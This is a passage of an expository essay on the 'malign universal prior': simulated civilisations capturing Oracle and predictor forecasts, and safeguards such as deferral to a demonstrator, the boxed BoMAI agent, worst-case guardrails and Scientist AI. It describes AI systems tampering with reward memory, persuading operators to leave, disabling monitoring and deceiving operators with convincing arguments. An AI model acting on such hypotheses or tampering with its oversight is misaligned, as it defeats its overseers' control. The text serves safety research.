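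2. A civilisation might run such simulations to make real Oracles reach this very conclusion and so influence the people who rely on them. Matolcsi calls this *anthropic capture*.
3. What the simulators want depends on which values are common among civilisations. The aliens' values happen to be more common than human values, so the simulators probably favour the aliens.
4. In the simulations, an Oracle that recommends war will therefore see the President disapprove, and one that recommends giving in will see the President approve.
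5. Approval is more likely after giving in, so the Oracle recommends giving in.

The Oracle doesn't have to be nearly certain that it is in a simulation. Suppose that in the real world the President would approve of war with probability 0.9 and of giving in with probability 0.2. If $p$ is the probability of being in a simulation, the Oracle's forecasts are

$$P(\text{approval}\mid\text{war})=0.9(1-p),\qquad P(\text{approval}\mid\text{giving in})=0.2(1-p)+p$$

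Giving in has the higher forecast once $p$ is above about 0.41. With a million simulations for each real case, $p$ is 0.999999.

Matolcsi considers it irrelevant whether the universal prior is computable, or whether civilisations could arise in very simple programs, because the simulators could live in a universe like ours and run more simulations. He connects the two versions of the argument through infinite universes, where every kind of case occurs infinitely often and so counting cases makes no sense. The Oracle then has to weight the cases somehow, and one way is by description length. Under that weighting, a single simulation in a place with a very short description can count as much as millions of others.

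This answers nostalgebraist's point about computability, but like Yudkowsky's version it requires the Oracle to count its possible copies. The designers of a bounded predictor don't have to build it to do that. The Oracle also has to estimate the values of civilisations it has never observed. If it got the third step wrong, it would recommend war. Matolcsi thinks that probably none of this matters in the real world, at least in the medium term, because truthful Oracles are hard to build and dangerous to rely on for more ordinary reasons.

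### Probabilities and stakes

In Matolcsi's story, aliens are taking over a farmer's planet. The farmer asks why anyone who only wanted to influence Oracles would simulate a poor farmer's life in such detail. The Oracle agrees that this would be a good argument if the farmer existed outside the one sentence the Oracle has just heard. The farmer and the Oracle have different evidence, so they can reasonably assign different probabilities to being in a simulation. People who act on the Oracle's forecast are then relying on a probability that would be wrong for them.

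Matolcsi thinks the larger mistake was to ask for a probability instead of an expected value. The real decision affects large parts of a universe, while the same decision in a low-compute simulation affects very little. Suppose there are a million simulated cases for each real one, but the real decision affects a trillion times as much as each simulated one. The real case then matters a million times as much as all the simulated cases together, so people should choose war even if they are almost certainly in a simulation.

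Matolcsi applies this to his own life. He believes he is probably in a simulation whenever he writes about simulations, but he makes decisions almost as if he were in the real world. He admits that some simulations could be large enough to matter, and that it is unclear how a purely selfish person should act on this reasoning.

### Why a better notion of simplicity may not help

Xu partly blames the universal prior's strange notion of simplicity, which ignores running time. Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher in AI alignment theory, disagrees in a review of *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*. She thinks the danger requires only that a predictor prefer simple explanations, use hypotheses that refer directly to its own observations, and reason well enough to estimate what civilisations in other universes would do. She calls predictors that use such hypotheses "cartesian".

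In Kosoy's illustration, seven wizards summon a being with godlike intelligence and no memories to save their world. The being soon understands the world's laws, and supposing that the world is a simulation wouldn't explain them any better. But the being also tries to explain why it sees the world as the summoned being and not as a milkmaid or some water in the sea. The laws don't explain this, but the existence of simulators would, because simulators who wanted to influence the being would choose this point of view. The being concludes that simulators summoned it, and sets out to do what they want.

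The camera's location has the same role in Christiano's argument. A predictor can conclude that simulators exist by reasoning about them, without running their universe, so a penalty on computation time might not prevent this. Kosoy therefore expects the problem to affect speed priors and artificial neural networks too, and thinks a robust solution probably requires hypotheses that don't refer directly to the predictor's observations.

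A commenter replied that it was hard to imagine being more than 95 per cent confident in any argument of this kind, because the whole approach might be mistaken. Kosoy answered that this is only because nobody has worked out the theory, and that high confidence would be reasonable if a theory of simulators explained the exact values of physical constants that nothing else could explain. This is fair, but no such theory exists, so the answer shows only that a very capable predictor might become confident.

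Another reply was that it is wasteful to predict the world by reasoning about how smarter agents would reason about it, because a good predictor would learn what those agents know and use it directly. This gives designers a reason to avoid the wasteful kind of predictor, but doesn't show that they will succeed.

### Whether a user can ignore the simulators

Wyeth at first thought that a predictor might be right to believe in simulators, and one commenter on Xu's post concluded that reality, rather than the prior, is malign. If so, a different prior wouldn't help, and designers should build agents that can cope with the possibility of hostile simulators.

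The argument for calling the belief an error is that its weights come from description lengths, which nobody has shown to match how often anything occurs. Wyeth's later point that the universal prior leaves out that somebody built the sensor also supports this view.

Another response is to accept the belief but refuse to act on it. A commenter on *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* argued that simulators will reproduce the record from a user's camera only if they expect to influence the user. If they can tell that the user would ignore them, they have no reason to reproduce it, so their program doesn't match the record and the data rule the program out. A user who reliably ignores simulators therefore has good reason to think that none are involved.

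The commenter's opponent replied that an agent needs a model of its situation before it can choose a policy, and that this model comes from the prior. An agent hypothesis may appear to the agent that holds it only as a sudden forecast that most actions will have terrible results. To ignore that forecast, the agent would have to distrust the model it uses for every other decision. The proposed policy also relies on a notion of what agents elsewhere would have done if the user's way of deciding had been different, and the commenter admitted that nobody has formalised this.

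nostalgebraist applied similar reasoning to the agents themselves. If they also live in a computable world and use the prior to work out which one, they are potential victims as well as potential manipulators. An agent that expects others to reason as it does would see that choosing to manipulate means living among manipulators. All of them might therefore refrain, and users could then trust the prior without filtering it. Another participant in the thread accepted this as a fair point.

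Christiano's equilibrium argument leads to the opposite conclusion, that civilisations join in for as long as the influence justifies the effort. The two arguments differ on whether each civilisation treats its own choice as evidence about what the others will choose. nostalgebraist's version also fails for any civilisation that never relies on such a predictor, because it can manipulate others without risking the same treatment.

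Someone who already knows what is at stake can coherently ignore simulators. The user with the camera can decide in advance that only the real outcome matters, however likely it is that they are in a simulation. To follow this policy, the user needs the probability that the next bit is a 1 *given that* no simulators chose it. The predictor returns only one number, which combines the intended hypothesis with everything else that fits the record. Separating them requires a formal definition of which programs count as simulations, which participants in these discussions consider difficult to give. If a 990-bit agent hypothesis leads the predictor to give a 0 a probability of 99.9 per cent, the user sees the same forecast as if the camera were really about to record a 0.

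## Ways of using a predictor that limit the damage of a false hypothesis

When a predictor averages its hypotheses into one forecast, the user can't see how much they disagree. If the user could see the leading hypotheses separately, they might notice that the second, with a thousandth of the weight of the first, predicts the opposite bit. Some safeguards use this information. Others change the prior or limit the questions for which the user relies on the predictor.

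### Deferring to a person

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes a learner that imitates a person, the *demonstrator*, and, when unsure, asks the demonstrator to choose the action. Each of its hypotheses is a model of the demonstrator that assigns a probability to every available action. Whenever the demonstrator acts, the learner updates the weights of its hypotheses by Bayes' rule.

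At each step the learner ranks its hypotheses from heaviest to lightest. It keeps each hypothesis whose weight is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined weight of that hypothesis and all those ranked above it. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.05 and four hypotheses have weights of 0.60, 0.30, 0.08 and 0.02. The learner keeps the third because 0.08 is more than 5 per cent of 0.98, and drops the fourth because 0.02 is less than 5 per cent of 1.

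For each action, the learner then takes the lowest probability that any remaining hypothesis gives it.

| Leading hypothesis | Action A | Action B |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Second | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Third | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| **Lowest** | **0.6** | **0.1** |

The learner takes action A with probability 0.6 and action B with probability 0.1, and defers to the demonstrator with the remaining probability of 0.3. If the true hypothesis is one of the three, the learner is never more likely to take an action without deferring than the demonstrator is to take that action.

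The same rule works for forecasting bits. Suppose a 990-bit agent hypothesis and the 1,000-bit intended hypothesis have both matched the camera's record, and no other hypothesis has significant weight. The intended hypothesis has 1/1,025 of the weight, so it stays among the leading hypotheses if $\alpha$ is $10^{-5}$. At the decisive step the two hypotheses predict opposite bits. The lowest probability that either gives to each bit is therefore 0, and the predictor is certain to ask a person. A weighted average would have given the false bit a probability of 99.9 per cent.

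### How often the learner defers

The guarantee has two parts. If the true hypothesis starts with weight $w$, it stays among the leading hypotheses forever with probability at least $1-\alpha/w$. The threshold therefore has to be well below $w$, and Cohen and colleagues suggest a few orders of magnitude. The other part limits deferral. If $\theta_t$ is the probability of deferring at step $t$ and there are $|A|$ actions, then

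$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \theta_t^3\Big] \le \frac{|A|}{\alpha^3}\left(\frac{24}{w}+12\right)$$

The theorem limits the sum of the cubes of the deferral probabilities, which is weaker than limiting the number of deferrals. If the learner deferred with probability $1/\sqrt{t}$ at step $t$, this sum would be only about 2.6, but the learner would defer about 2,000 times in the first million steps and never stop entirely. The theorem does ensure that deferral eventually becomes rare. How soon depends heavily on the threshold $\alpha$, because making it ten times smaller makes the limit a thousand times larger.

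The limit is too large to be useful when the true hypothesis has a prior weight of $2^{-1000}$. Setting $\alpha$ to $2^{-1010}$ keeps the chance of dropping the true hypothesis below 0.1 per cent, but with two actions the limit is then about $2^{4036}$. Each term of the sum is at most 1, so the learner could defer at every one of its first $2^{4036}$ steps without violating the theorem.

With that threshold, a predictor would defer almost every time, because one leading hypothesis that disagrees completely is enough to trigger deferral. During the first trillion steps, a rival that differs from the intended hypothesis only at the next step takes at most about 60 extra bits to describe, so some such rival always has far more than $2^{-1010}$ of the total weight.

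A useful threshold must be low enough to keep the intended hypothesis and high enough to exclude these accidental rivals. If agents lead the intended hypothesis by 10 bits and the accidental rivals trail it by 50, a threshold of $10^{-5}$ does both. But the user can't measure either gap, and Cohen and colleagues offer no general guidance on estimating $w$. They suggest letting the demonstrator act alone at first, so that the data rule out many wrong hypotheses and the true one begins with more weight. They add that this helps least when each wrong hypothesis differs from the truth at only one step, which is how agents waiting for a single decision would behave.

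The method performs far better on a small problem. In the paper's toy example, a travel agent chooses four yes-or-no features of restaurants for three fussy clients, and the learner has about half a million models of how the agent chooses. With $\alpha$ at $10^{-14}$, the learner asked for help about 487 times in 32,768 steps, or roughly 4 per cent of the times a client needed a recommendation. No client quit in 20 runs. If all the models start with equal weight, the theorem's limit for this example is about $2\times10^{50}$, so it can be extremely loose.

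Another theorem shows that if an event, such as a disaster, would have been very unlikely with the demonstrator in charge, it is also unlikely with the learner in charge, provided that the true hypothesis has stayed among the leading ones and the world reacts in the same way to both. The bound is again weak. Even if the true hypothesis starts with half the weight, $\alpha$ is 0.01 and there are only two actions, the formula gives no useful bound for a single step unless the demonstrator's probability of causing the event is below about $10^{-214}$.

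### What deferral leaves to the person

All these results assume that the true model of the demonstrator is among the hypotheses, which Cohen and colleagues admit is often unrealistic. They make the method computable by allowing only linear-time programs, but a bounded agent would still have to search an enormous number of them.

The guarantee also covers only acting as the demonstrator would. A person who receives the camera question may not know what the camera will show next. Deferral prevents the agents from choosing the answer, but the user then needs another source of information.

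Agents can still force a deferral by making their hypothesis disagree with the others. One deferral may be harmless, but if thousands of users consult similar predictors, the same hypothesis could make all the predictors defer in the same emergency, when too few people are available to answer.

In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) think that Christiano's argument does not give good reason to expect advanced imitators to cause human extinction. Even if they are right, an imitator could still sometimes give a user a harmful false answer. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) proposes a related principle for fine-tuned systems, "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

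### A boxed agent with limited memory

A speed prior penalises a hypothesis for its running time. In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) penalise memory use instead, to exclude a different kind of false hypothesis.

The BoMAI agent runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. Opening the door ends the episode, with no reward for any remaining steps. BoMAI plans only for the current episode's reward, which is final before the agent can affect the outside world, so power outside the room can't increase that reward.

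This reasoning fails if BoMAI is wrong about what its reward is. One hypothesis might equate the reward with the number the operator types, and another with the number stored in the computer's memory. The two fit the data equally well until somebody tampers with the memory. Under the second hypothesis, BoMAI could gain by persuading the operator to leave and start a process that later changes the stored number.

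Cohen and colleagues therefore limit what a hypothesis can compute during an episode. Each hypothesis gets a short tape of $\ell$ memory cells to use during episodes, and an unlimited tape that it can use only between them. The hypothesis's weight is proportional to $\beta^\ell$, for some $\beta$ below 1. A hypothesis about the typed reward has to track only the room during an episode, and can update its model of the outside world afterwards. The hypothesis about the stored number also has to track the outside world during the episode, so it should need more cells. If $\beta$ is 1/2, 20 extra cells divide its weight by about a million.

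BoMAI plans using its most probable hypothesis. A hypothesis is *benign* if, in it, the current episode's rewards don't depend on outside events caused by BoMAI's actions in that episode. By the theorem, as $\beta$ approaches 0, the probability that the most probable hypothesis is benign in every episode from some point on approaches 1.

The proof assumes that the true environment is among the hypotheses and that every sufficiently accurate hypothesis that isn't benign needs more memory than the true one. To support the memory assumption, Cohen and colleagues surveyed programs that scored above the median on a public leaderboard of simulated tasks, and found that programs for larger environments used more memory. They call this a proof of concept, and it is weak evidence about hypotheses that model the whole world.

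BoMAI also needs a human mentor, who takes over for entire episodes when BoMAI expects to learn a lot from watching. In the limit, BoMAI earns at least as much reward as the mentor. To do this, it has to simulate the world under many hypotheses, which no bounded agent can do.

The memory penalty offers little protection against agent hypotheses because it ignores what a program does between episodes. A program could simulate a whole civilisation then and carry a short plan into the next episode. A hypothesis that keeps departing from the truth is eventually dropped, but the theorem doesn't bound how long this takes. The box doesn't help with the camera either, because the user takes the answer out of the room and acts on it.

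### Acting on the worst plausible hypothesis

An agent can also estimate an action's harm under each of the leading hypotheses and use the most pessimistic estimate. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) compares this to consulting a committee in which one unidentified member has the correct theory. If even the most worried member thinks an action is safe enough, the correct member does too.

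Suppose three theories have weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and assign probabilities of 0.001, 0.002 and 0.4 to an action causing harm. The weighted average is about 0.04. A guardrail that rejects actions with a harm probability above 0.05 would allow this action if it used the average, but reject it if it used the highest of the three probabilities.

The guardrail selects its leading theories by the same rule as the imitation learner. If $\alpha$ is less than $\delta w$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$, at every step and for every action,

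$$P(\text{harm}\mid\text{truth}) \le \max_{i\,\in\,\text{leading}} P(\text{harm}\mid i)$$

Unlike the bound on total error, this inequality holds at the decisive step as well as on average. It relies on the fact that, under Bayesian updating, the chance that the true theory's weight ever falls below a fraction $\delta$ of its starting weight is at most $\delta$. The observations need not be independent. When they are, a simpler rule that uses the theory with the highest product of weight and harm probability works after enough data, but the theorem doesn't establish how much is enough.

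The guarantee applies in only one direction, so its effect differs between two kinds of deception. Suppose a bet earns 1 if the next bit is a 1 and loses 10 if it is a 0, and the agents have their 10-bit lead.

| Rule | True bit is 0, agents predict 1 | True bit is 1, agents predict 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all hypotheses | Acts and loses 10 | Does nothing |
| Deferral, $\alpha=10^{-5}$ | A person decides | A person decides |
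| Worst plausible hypothesis, $\alpha=10^{-5}$ | Does nothing | Does nothing |
| Either safeguard, $\alpha=0.01$ | Acts and loses 10 | Does nothing |

With a low enough threshold, the worst-case rule stops the agents from luring the user into a disaster. But it makes it easier for them to block a useful action, since a prediction of harm from any one of the leading hypotheses is enough to reject it. An $\alpha$ of $2^{-1010}$ would again let in accidental rivals, some of which predict harm from whatever the user is considering, so the guardrail would reject everything. Bengio and colleagues list excessive caution as an open problem and suggest that a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour might help.

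They tested the guardrails on a simulated gambling machine with ten arms. The reward from each arm depended on a hidden string of ten bits, and the machine exploded if a single reward exceeded a threshold. Over 10,000 games of up to 25 moves, a guardrail with $\alpha$ close to 0 rejected nearly every move, so the agent rarely died but earned little. With $\alpha$ close to 1, the guardrail rejected few moves and the agent often died. For values in between, it did about as well as a guardrail that used the average, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The theorem's guarantee applies in this game only if $\alpha$ is below 1/1,024, because the agent starts by giving equal probability to 1,024 possible strings. The experiment confirms the trade-off between safety and reward but doesn't show that the worst-case rule beats the average at useful settings.

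The rule can help when records are unreliable. One theory might define harm by what happened, and another by what the monitoring system recorded. No data can distinguish the two while the system works, and if somebody disables it, the data favour the second theory, which is wrong. With a small enough $\alpha$, both theories are likely to be among the leading ones until the system is disabled. If the theory based on what happened counts tampering as harm, the guardrail can block the first attempt to tamper.

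A bounded agent's main difficulty is finding the leading theories. Bengio and colleagues consider this much harder than approximating the weights alone, and suggest training a neural network to do part of the work. They leave open how to correct for the network's mistakes, including any that an agent proposing actions might learn to exploit.

### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a *Scientist AI*, a system that explains and predicts the world without pursuing goals. According to *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025), its developers would train it from scratch to approximate a Bayesian posterior, which is the probability of each theory given the data. People could use it for research or as a guardrail on another AI.

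*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives a safety argument for its predictor. The training data distinguish facts from claims, so "the valve is sound" and "an engineer wrote that the valve is sound" are separate statements. Training rewards the predictor for matching the posterior on a fixed set of data, and never for what happens after people use its answers. In use, a guardrail withholds an answer if the predictor estimates that releasing it would raise the odds of a specified harm too much.

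The main theorem is about the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, one that would raise those odds beyond a set limit despite the guardrail. Sort all possible predictors into bands by how badly they fit the training objective. Let $R_{\text{shell}}$ be the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band before training, and $C_{\text{bad}}$ the largest factor by which training can raise that fraction. Then at every stage of training,

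$$P(\text{dangerous}) \le C_{\text{bad}}\,R_{\text{shell}}$$

If at most one predictor in a trillion is dangerous in each band, and training raises that proportion at most a thousandfold, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most one in a billion. The proof is short because it only averages over the bands. The argument depends on both numbers being small, which Bengio and colleagues argue for without measuring either.

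The paper argues that $R_{\text{shell}}$ should be small because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. In an idealised version of the argument, a predictor's errors form a vector that has one dimension for each possible question and points in a random direction. Suppose there are 1,000 dimensions and 10 matter for harm. On average, those 10 contain 1 per cent of the squared error. If danger requires 10 per cent, the paper's formula limits the dangerous fraction to about $4\times10^{-32}$. But the errors of real networks needn't point in random directions, and the paper acknowledges that the estimate can fail if harmful errors lie in directions that the training objective barely penalises.

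The theorem also measures danger by the posterior's own probability of harm, which matters when an agent hypothesis dominates the posterior. Suppose such a hypothesis falsely predicts that opening the valve is harmless. A predictor that copies the posterior perfectly then has no training loss and doesn't count as dangerous.

Bengio and colleagues answer that a posterior can contain models of malicious agents without being malicious. If such a model dominated, people could discover this by asking the predictor to explain the data. The posterior would also assign a high probability to the harms that the malicious agent causes, so the guardrail would withhold more answers.

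A predictor that can be asked for explanations has an advantage over one that returns a single number, provided that the explanations mention the agents. The point about harm is less convincing. It works for a saboteur inside the world that the hypothesis describes, but the agents in Christiano's argument can output a record in which the valve opens safely, so that the harm occurs only in the user's world. The paper requires a neutral prior but doesn't prove that a simplicity prior is neutral in this sense.

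*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) objects that if a guardrail must be as intelligent as the AI it oversees, it is unclear why anyone would use the untrusted AI.

### Priors that locate the reasoner in its world

The safeguards so far leave agent hypotheses in the mixture and try to limit their influence, whereas Vanessa Kosoy wants to remove their advantage. In the AXRP podcast interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), she discusses malign priors together with *bridge rules*, which connect a description of the world to the predictor's observations, for example by specifying where the camera is. An agent hypothesis gains weight if its world makes this part of the description shorter.

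Kosoy and Appel, in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, try to do without bridge rules. Each of their hypotheses covers both the physical world and the results of computations. An operation called the *bridge transform* then determines, roughly, which computations that world runs. The reasoner is itself a computation, so the transform can find it in the world without a separate description of its location. ("Infra-Bayesian" means that a hypothesis can be a whole set of probability distributions, and the reasoner plans for the worst of them.)

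Suppose 300 of the camera's 1,000 bits describe physics and 700 describe the camera's place and sensor. The agents in Christiano's argument can save bits only on the 700, so they have nothing to save if the prior no longer requires those bits. However, a world with possibly simpler physics, whose inhabitants run a copy of the reasoner, would still be a possible hypothesis. The comparison would then depend on which world's laws are shorter, which nobody knows.

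Kosoy and Appel provide proofs for the formal theory, but the claim that it makes agent hypotheses harmless rests on an informal argument that doesn't estimate $R$, the ratio of the weight behind the false bit to the weight behind the true one. Under the theory, the reasoner can never prefer that a computation not run. This seems to conflict with ordinary human preferences, such as not wanting anyone to simulate a person in pain. A bounded agent can't yet use the theory as a safeguard, because the theory describes an ideal reasoner and not a practical program.

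### Asking only certain questions

A user can also keep an ordinary predictor and restrict the questions, without having to work out which of its hypotheses contain agents.

If a user limits the stake on each prediction, the bound on total error also limits the total loss. For a deterministic source whose shortest program is 1,000 bits long, the predictor makes at most 1,000 wrong guesses. A user who bets on the favoured bit and never risks more than £10 at a time can therefore lose at most £10,000, even if agents choose when the errors occur. A cut-off search gives the same protection if a correct hypothesis is within its limits. This works for routine decisions, but a good record on £10 bets isn't evidence that a million-pound bet is safe, because agents may be waiting for the larger bet.

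The outcomes also have to be known soon. Suppose the user asks for forecasts ten years ahead and makes 500 decisions before the first outcome is known. The predictor can't reduce the weight of a false hypothesis until then, so one hypothesis can spoil all 500 decisions. With daily outcomes, a hypothesis that confidently predicts the wrong bit loses its influence after one day. But requiring early outcomes rules out many of the questions people most want a powerful predictor to answer.

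If the user can check an answer before acting on it, the predictor doesn't need to be trustworthy. Someone who asks for the factors of a large number can multiply them, and a wrong answer wastes only a little time. Checking is harder when a person has to judge an argument. Cohen and colleagues point out that BoMAI has an incentive to be convincing, and to be correct only as far as the operator can tell the difference. They suggest asking it in the next episode for the best argument against its previous proposal, so that the operator becomes a better judge over time. They don't think it is dangerous if BoMAI deceives the operator, because people can adjust the system and try again. That is reasonable if the operator finds the mistake before anyone acts irreversibly on the proposal.

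The camera question is high-stakes, and the user can't check the forecast before deciding. It sometimes helps to ask where a crack is most likely, instead of whether the valve will hold, and send someone to look there. If the inspector finds a crack, the user knows about it without having to trust the predictor. If there is no crack there, the valve may still be cracked elsewhere.

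## Whether trained networks behave like universal predictors

Today, a bounded agent that needs a forecast is more likely to use a trained neural network than a search over programs. A neural network is a function with up to billions of adjustable numbers, called *parameters*. Training changes the parameters in small steps so that the network predicts known data better. Several researchers have argued that this process produces an approximation of the universal predictor. If they are right, some of the results about the universal predictor may also apply to networks already in use.

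### How training could produce a mixture

A network could come to resemble a universal predictor because of its training data, because its architecture (the fixed arrangement of its parts) favours simple functions, or for both reasons.

The toy case with *Ones*, *Coin*, *Alternate* and *Switch* shows how the data could do this. If we pick one of the four at random according to its starting weight, let it generate a sequence, and repeat this 57,000 times, about 10,000 of the sequences will begin with 1010, and about 8,500 of those will continue with a 1. The forecast with the lowest average log loss after 1010 is therefore 0.85, the same number that Bayes' rule gave. A network trained on these sequences can learn this forecast without a list of hypotheses or an explicit calculation of their weights. Researchers call this *meta-learning*, because the network learns how to learn about each new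 sequence from its opening bits.

The same holds for any mixture $\xi$. If a predictor $\rho$ forecasts sequences of $n$ bits drawn from $\xi$, its average log loss is

$$L_n(\rho) = H(\xi_{1:n}) + D_n(\xi\,\|\,\rho)$$

The first term is the mixture's own loss, which no training can reduce. The second is the predictor's average extra loss, which is zero only if its forecasts match the mixture's. So if the data come from random programs on a universal machine, the best possible network reproduces the universal prior. This assumes the network can represent the mixture and training finds the right parameters.

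### Networks trained on the output of random programs

In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) called those assumptions unrealistic and tested how closely ordinary networks can approximate a universal predictor. They generated sequences by running random programs in BrainPhoque, a programming language with seven instructions. Each program could run for at most 1,000 steps, use 200 memory cells and print 256 symbols. They trained five kinds of network in three sizes, each on about 64 million sequences. These included the *transformer*, the design behind current language models, and the *LSTM*, an older design that reads one symbol at a time and updates a memory.

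They also trained networks on sequences from random context trees, for which context tree weighting gives the best possible forecasts. Across 6,000 test sequences, the largest transformer matched those forecasts and the largest LSTM came close. This is good evidence that a network can learn Bayesian averaging over hypotheses, at least for a narrow class of them.

Nobody can compute the best forecasts for the program data, so Grau-Moya and colleagues compared the networks with an upper limit on the ideal predictor's loss. To get this limit, they took the program behind each sequence and removed its useless instructions. By dominance, if the shortened program has a prior probability of $2^{-40}$, the ideal predictor loses at most 40 bits on the whole sequence. Every kind of network had an average loss below this limit without seeing the programs, and larger networks generally did better than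 smaller ones. This shows that the networks learned many patterns, but it doesn't show how close they came to the ideal. The ideal predictor also benefits from every other program that prints the same sequence, so its loss may be far below the limit.

Training on program data made transformers slightly more accurate on 15 other algorithmic tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings.

The training data covered only a small part of the universal prior. A particular program with a probability of $2^{-40}$ had about one chance in 17,000 of appearing at least once among 64 million samples, and a particular 1,000-bit program had practically none. A network can predict the output of such a program only if that output resembles the output of programs that did appear. The networks did worse on sequences from longer programs.

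The sampling can be adjusted to favour useful programs. One adjustment increased the share of "interesting" programs 137-fold, and Grau-Moya and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, such adjustments keep the prior universal. Adjusting the sampling is a way to add prior knowledge, as is choosing the reference machine in Solomonoff's later view.

### How much a small training error can hide

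Real networks only come close to the mixture. In an October 2026 preprint, Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, calculate what this does to the error bound. (They used AI tools to draft the proofs, and state that they checked and revised them.) Suppose the network's average extra log loss over the entire sequence is at most $\eta$ bits. If the true source $\mu$ has starting weight $w(\mu)$, then the total expected squared error is at most

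$$\frac{e\ln 2}{e-1}\left(\log_2\frac{1}{w(\mu)}+\frac{\eta}{w(\mu)}\right)$$

The factor in front is about 1.1. This total counts the error on both possible bits, so it is twice the sum used earlier for the camera. The first term in the brackets is the familiar description length. The second term is new and grows exponentially with that length. If $\eta$ is 0.001 and the source has a weight of $2^{-30}$, the first term is 30 and the second is about a million. For a 1,000-bit source, the second term is about $10^{298}$, so the bound is useless.

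Li and Teng prove that the second term is unavoidable in general. Suppose a network reproduces the mixture exactly, except on one million-bit continuation of an opening stretch that the mixture gives a probability of $2^{-30}$. On that continuation, the network gives 0 and 1 equal probability at every bit. Only about one training sequence in a billion begins with that stretch, so the average loss rises by less than 0.001 bits. But a user whose camera produces that stretch and continuation will get a million useless forecasts.

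A single confident error is even harder to detect from training loss. If the network gives the true next bit a probability of one in a million after that stretch, its average loss rises by at most about 0.00000002 bits. That rise is too small to measure in practice, but the error could ruin a high-stakes decision.

The guarantee is much better when averaged over all sources, weighted as in the training data: the extra squared error is then at most about 0.0007 when $\eta$ is 0.001. A network can therefore do very well on a broad benchmark and badly on one rare source. Like the original error bound, this guarantee does not restrict when errors occur. It is also an average over sources, while the user has only one camera.

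Training on more data of the relevant kind helps. Suppose 1 per cent of the training sequences come from cameras like the user's and $\eta$ is again 0.001. By Li and Teng's theorem, the network's total extra squared error, averaged over those cameras, is at most about 5.8 compared with a mixture over those cameras alone. This bound still applies only to the average over cameras, and it assumes that training has reached this $\eta$. A network trained on finite data may even give zero probability to a possible event that never appeared in training.

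### Whether networks prefer simple functions

Training data can't determine every forecast, so the network's architecture matters too. For example, seven yes-or-no values can be combined into 128 possible inputs, so there are $2^{128}$ functions that return a 0 or a 1 for each input. If all of them were equally likely, seeing the answers for 100 inputs would reveal nothing about the other 28, because for each of those, half of the functions that fit the data would return 0 and half would return 1. A learner therefore can't generalise unless it prefers some functions to others.

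In a 2025 paper that Sterkenburg discusses, Mingard and colleagues studied this preference by examining which functions of yes-or-no inputs a simple, fully connected network computes when its parameters are random. The probability of a function $f$ roughly followed $2^{-\tilde K(f)}$, where $\tilde K$ estimates description length using Lempel–Ziv compression, a method that shortens data by referring back to repeated stretches. The result was not sensitive to the distribution used to draw the parameters.

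This resembles the universal prior, but $\tilde K$ can differ greatly from $K$. A short program can print the first million binary digits of pi, but a Lempel–Ziv compressor can barely shorten them. A prior based on $\tilde K$ would therefore give those digits about as little probability as random ones. The result also applies to networks with random parameters, before training, so it does not by itself establish what a trained network will predict.

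*Binarized neural networks converge toward algorithmic simplicity* provides some evidence about training itself, from small networks whose parameters can take only two values. An estimate of complexity based on short programs often followed the training loss more closely than entropy, a purely statistical measure, did. This advantage disappeared when the researchers shuffled the labels or used random data, which suggests that the estimate reflected real structure. They limit the finding to small networks of this kind.

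### Compression as a measure of prediction

A predictor can also serve as a compressor. A method called *arithmetic coding* uses its forecasts to compress data into a file whose length in bits is about equal to the predictor's total log loss on that data. The file's length therefore measures the quantity that the log-loss inequality limits.

By this measure, networks predict very well. They lead the Hutter Prize, a contest to compress one gigabyte of Wikipedia, according to *An Introduction to Compression-Based Machine Learning* (2026). The top entry combines many networks and predicts one bit at a time. Similar methods lead a contest to compress driving video, which is closer to the user's problem.

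*Compression via Pre-trained Transformers* (Heurtel-Depeiges, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) reports that large general-purpose models compress worse than standard programs once the compressed file has to include the network. A billion parameters of 16 bits each take up two gigabytes, twice the size of the uncompressed Wikipedia file. One of the leading contest methods avoids storing the parameters by training its network on the file during compression, so that the decompressor can repeat the same training.

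Heurtel-Depeiges and colleagues also trained smaller transformers on 165 gigabytes of text, images or audio to find sizes at which they could compete with standard compressors. Even small models could do well on several kinds of data if they had trained on them, but unlike large general-purpose models, they generally transferred poorly to kinds they had not seen. A network's good results on text may therefore not carry over to data from an unusual sensor.

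Whether the parameters should count depends on the question. Someone who already has the network cares only about its forecasts. But the universal prior weights a program by its full length, so a program containing two gigabytes of parameters starts with a weight of about $2^{-16{,}000{,}000{,}000}$.

### Proofs about language models

Wan and Mei (2025), in *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction*, claim to prove that training a language model approximates the universal prior $M$. They build a program for each string $x$ from the model's parameters, a compressed copy of $x$, the number of steps needed to decode it, and a random seed. The program decodes $x$ and then uses the model to continue it. Adding up $2^{-\text{length}}$ over all seeds gives $\bar M(x)$, which can't exceed $M(x)$ because $M$ includes these programs and others. Lower training loss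 means a shorter compressed copy, so $\bar M(x)$ rises towards $M(x)$.

The argument relies on moving the network's parameters into the reference machine so that the programs don't have to contain them. The machine is then built around the network it is supposed to justify. The inequality $\bar M(x)\le M(x)$ would also hold if a coin-flipping predictor replaced the language model, which illustrates Sterkenburg's point that any computable predictor approximates some universal prior.

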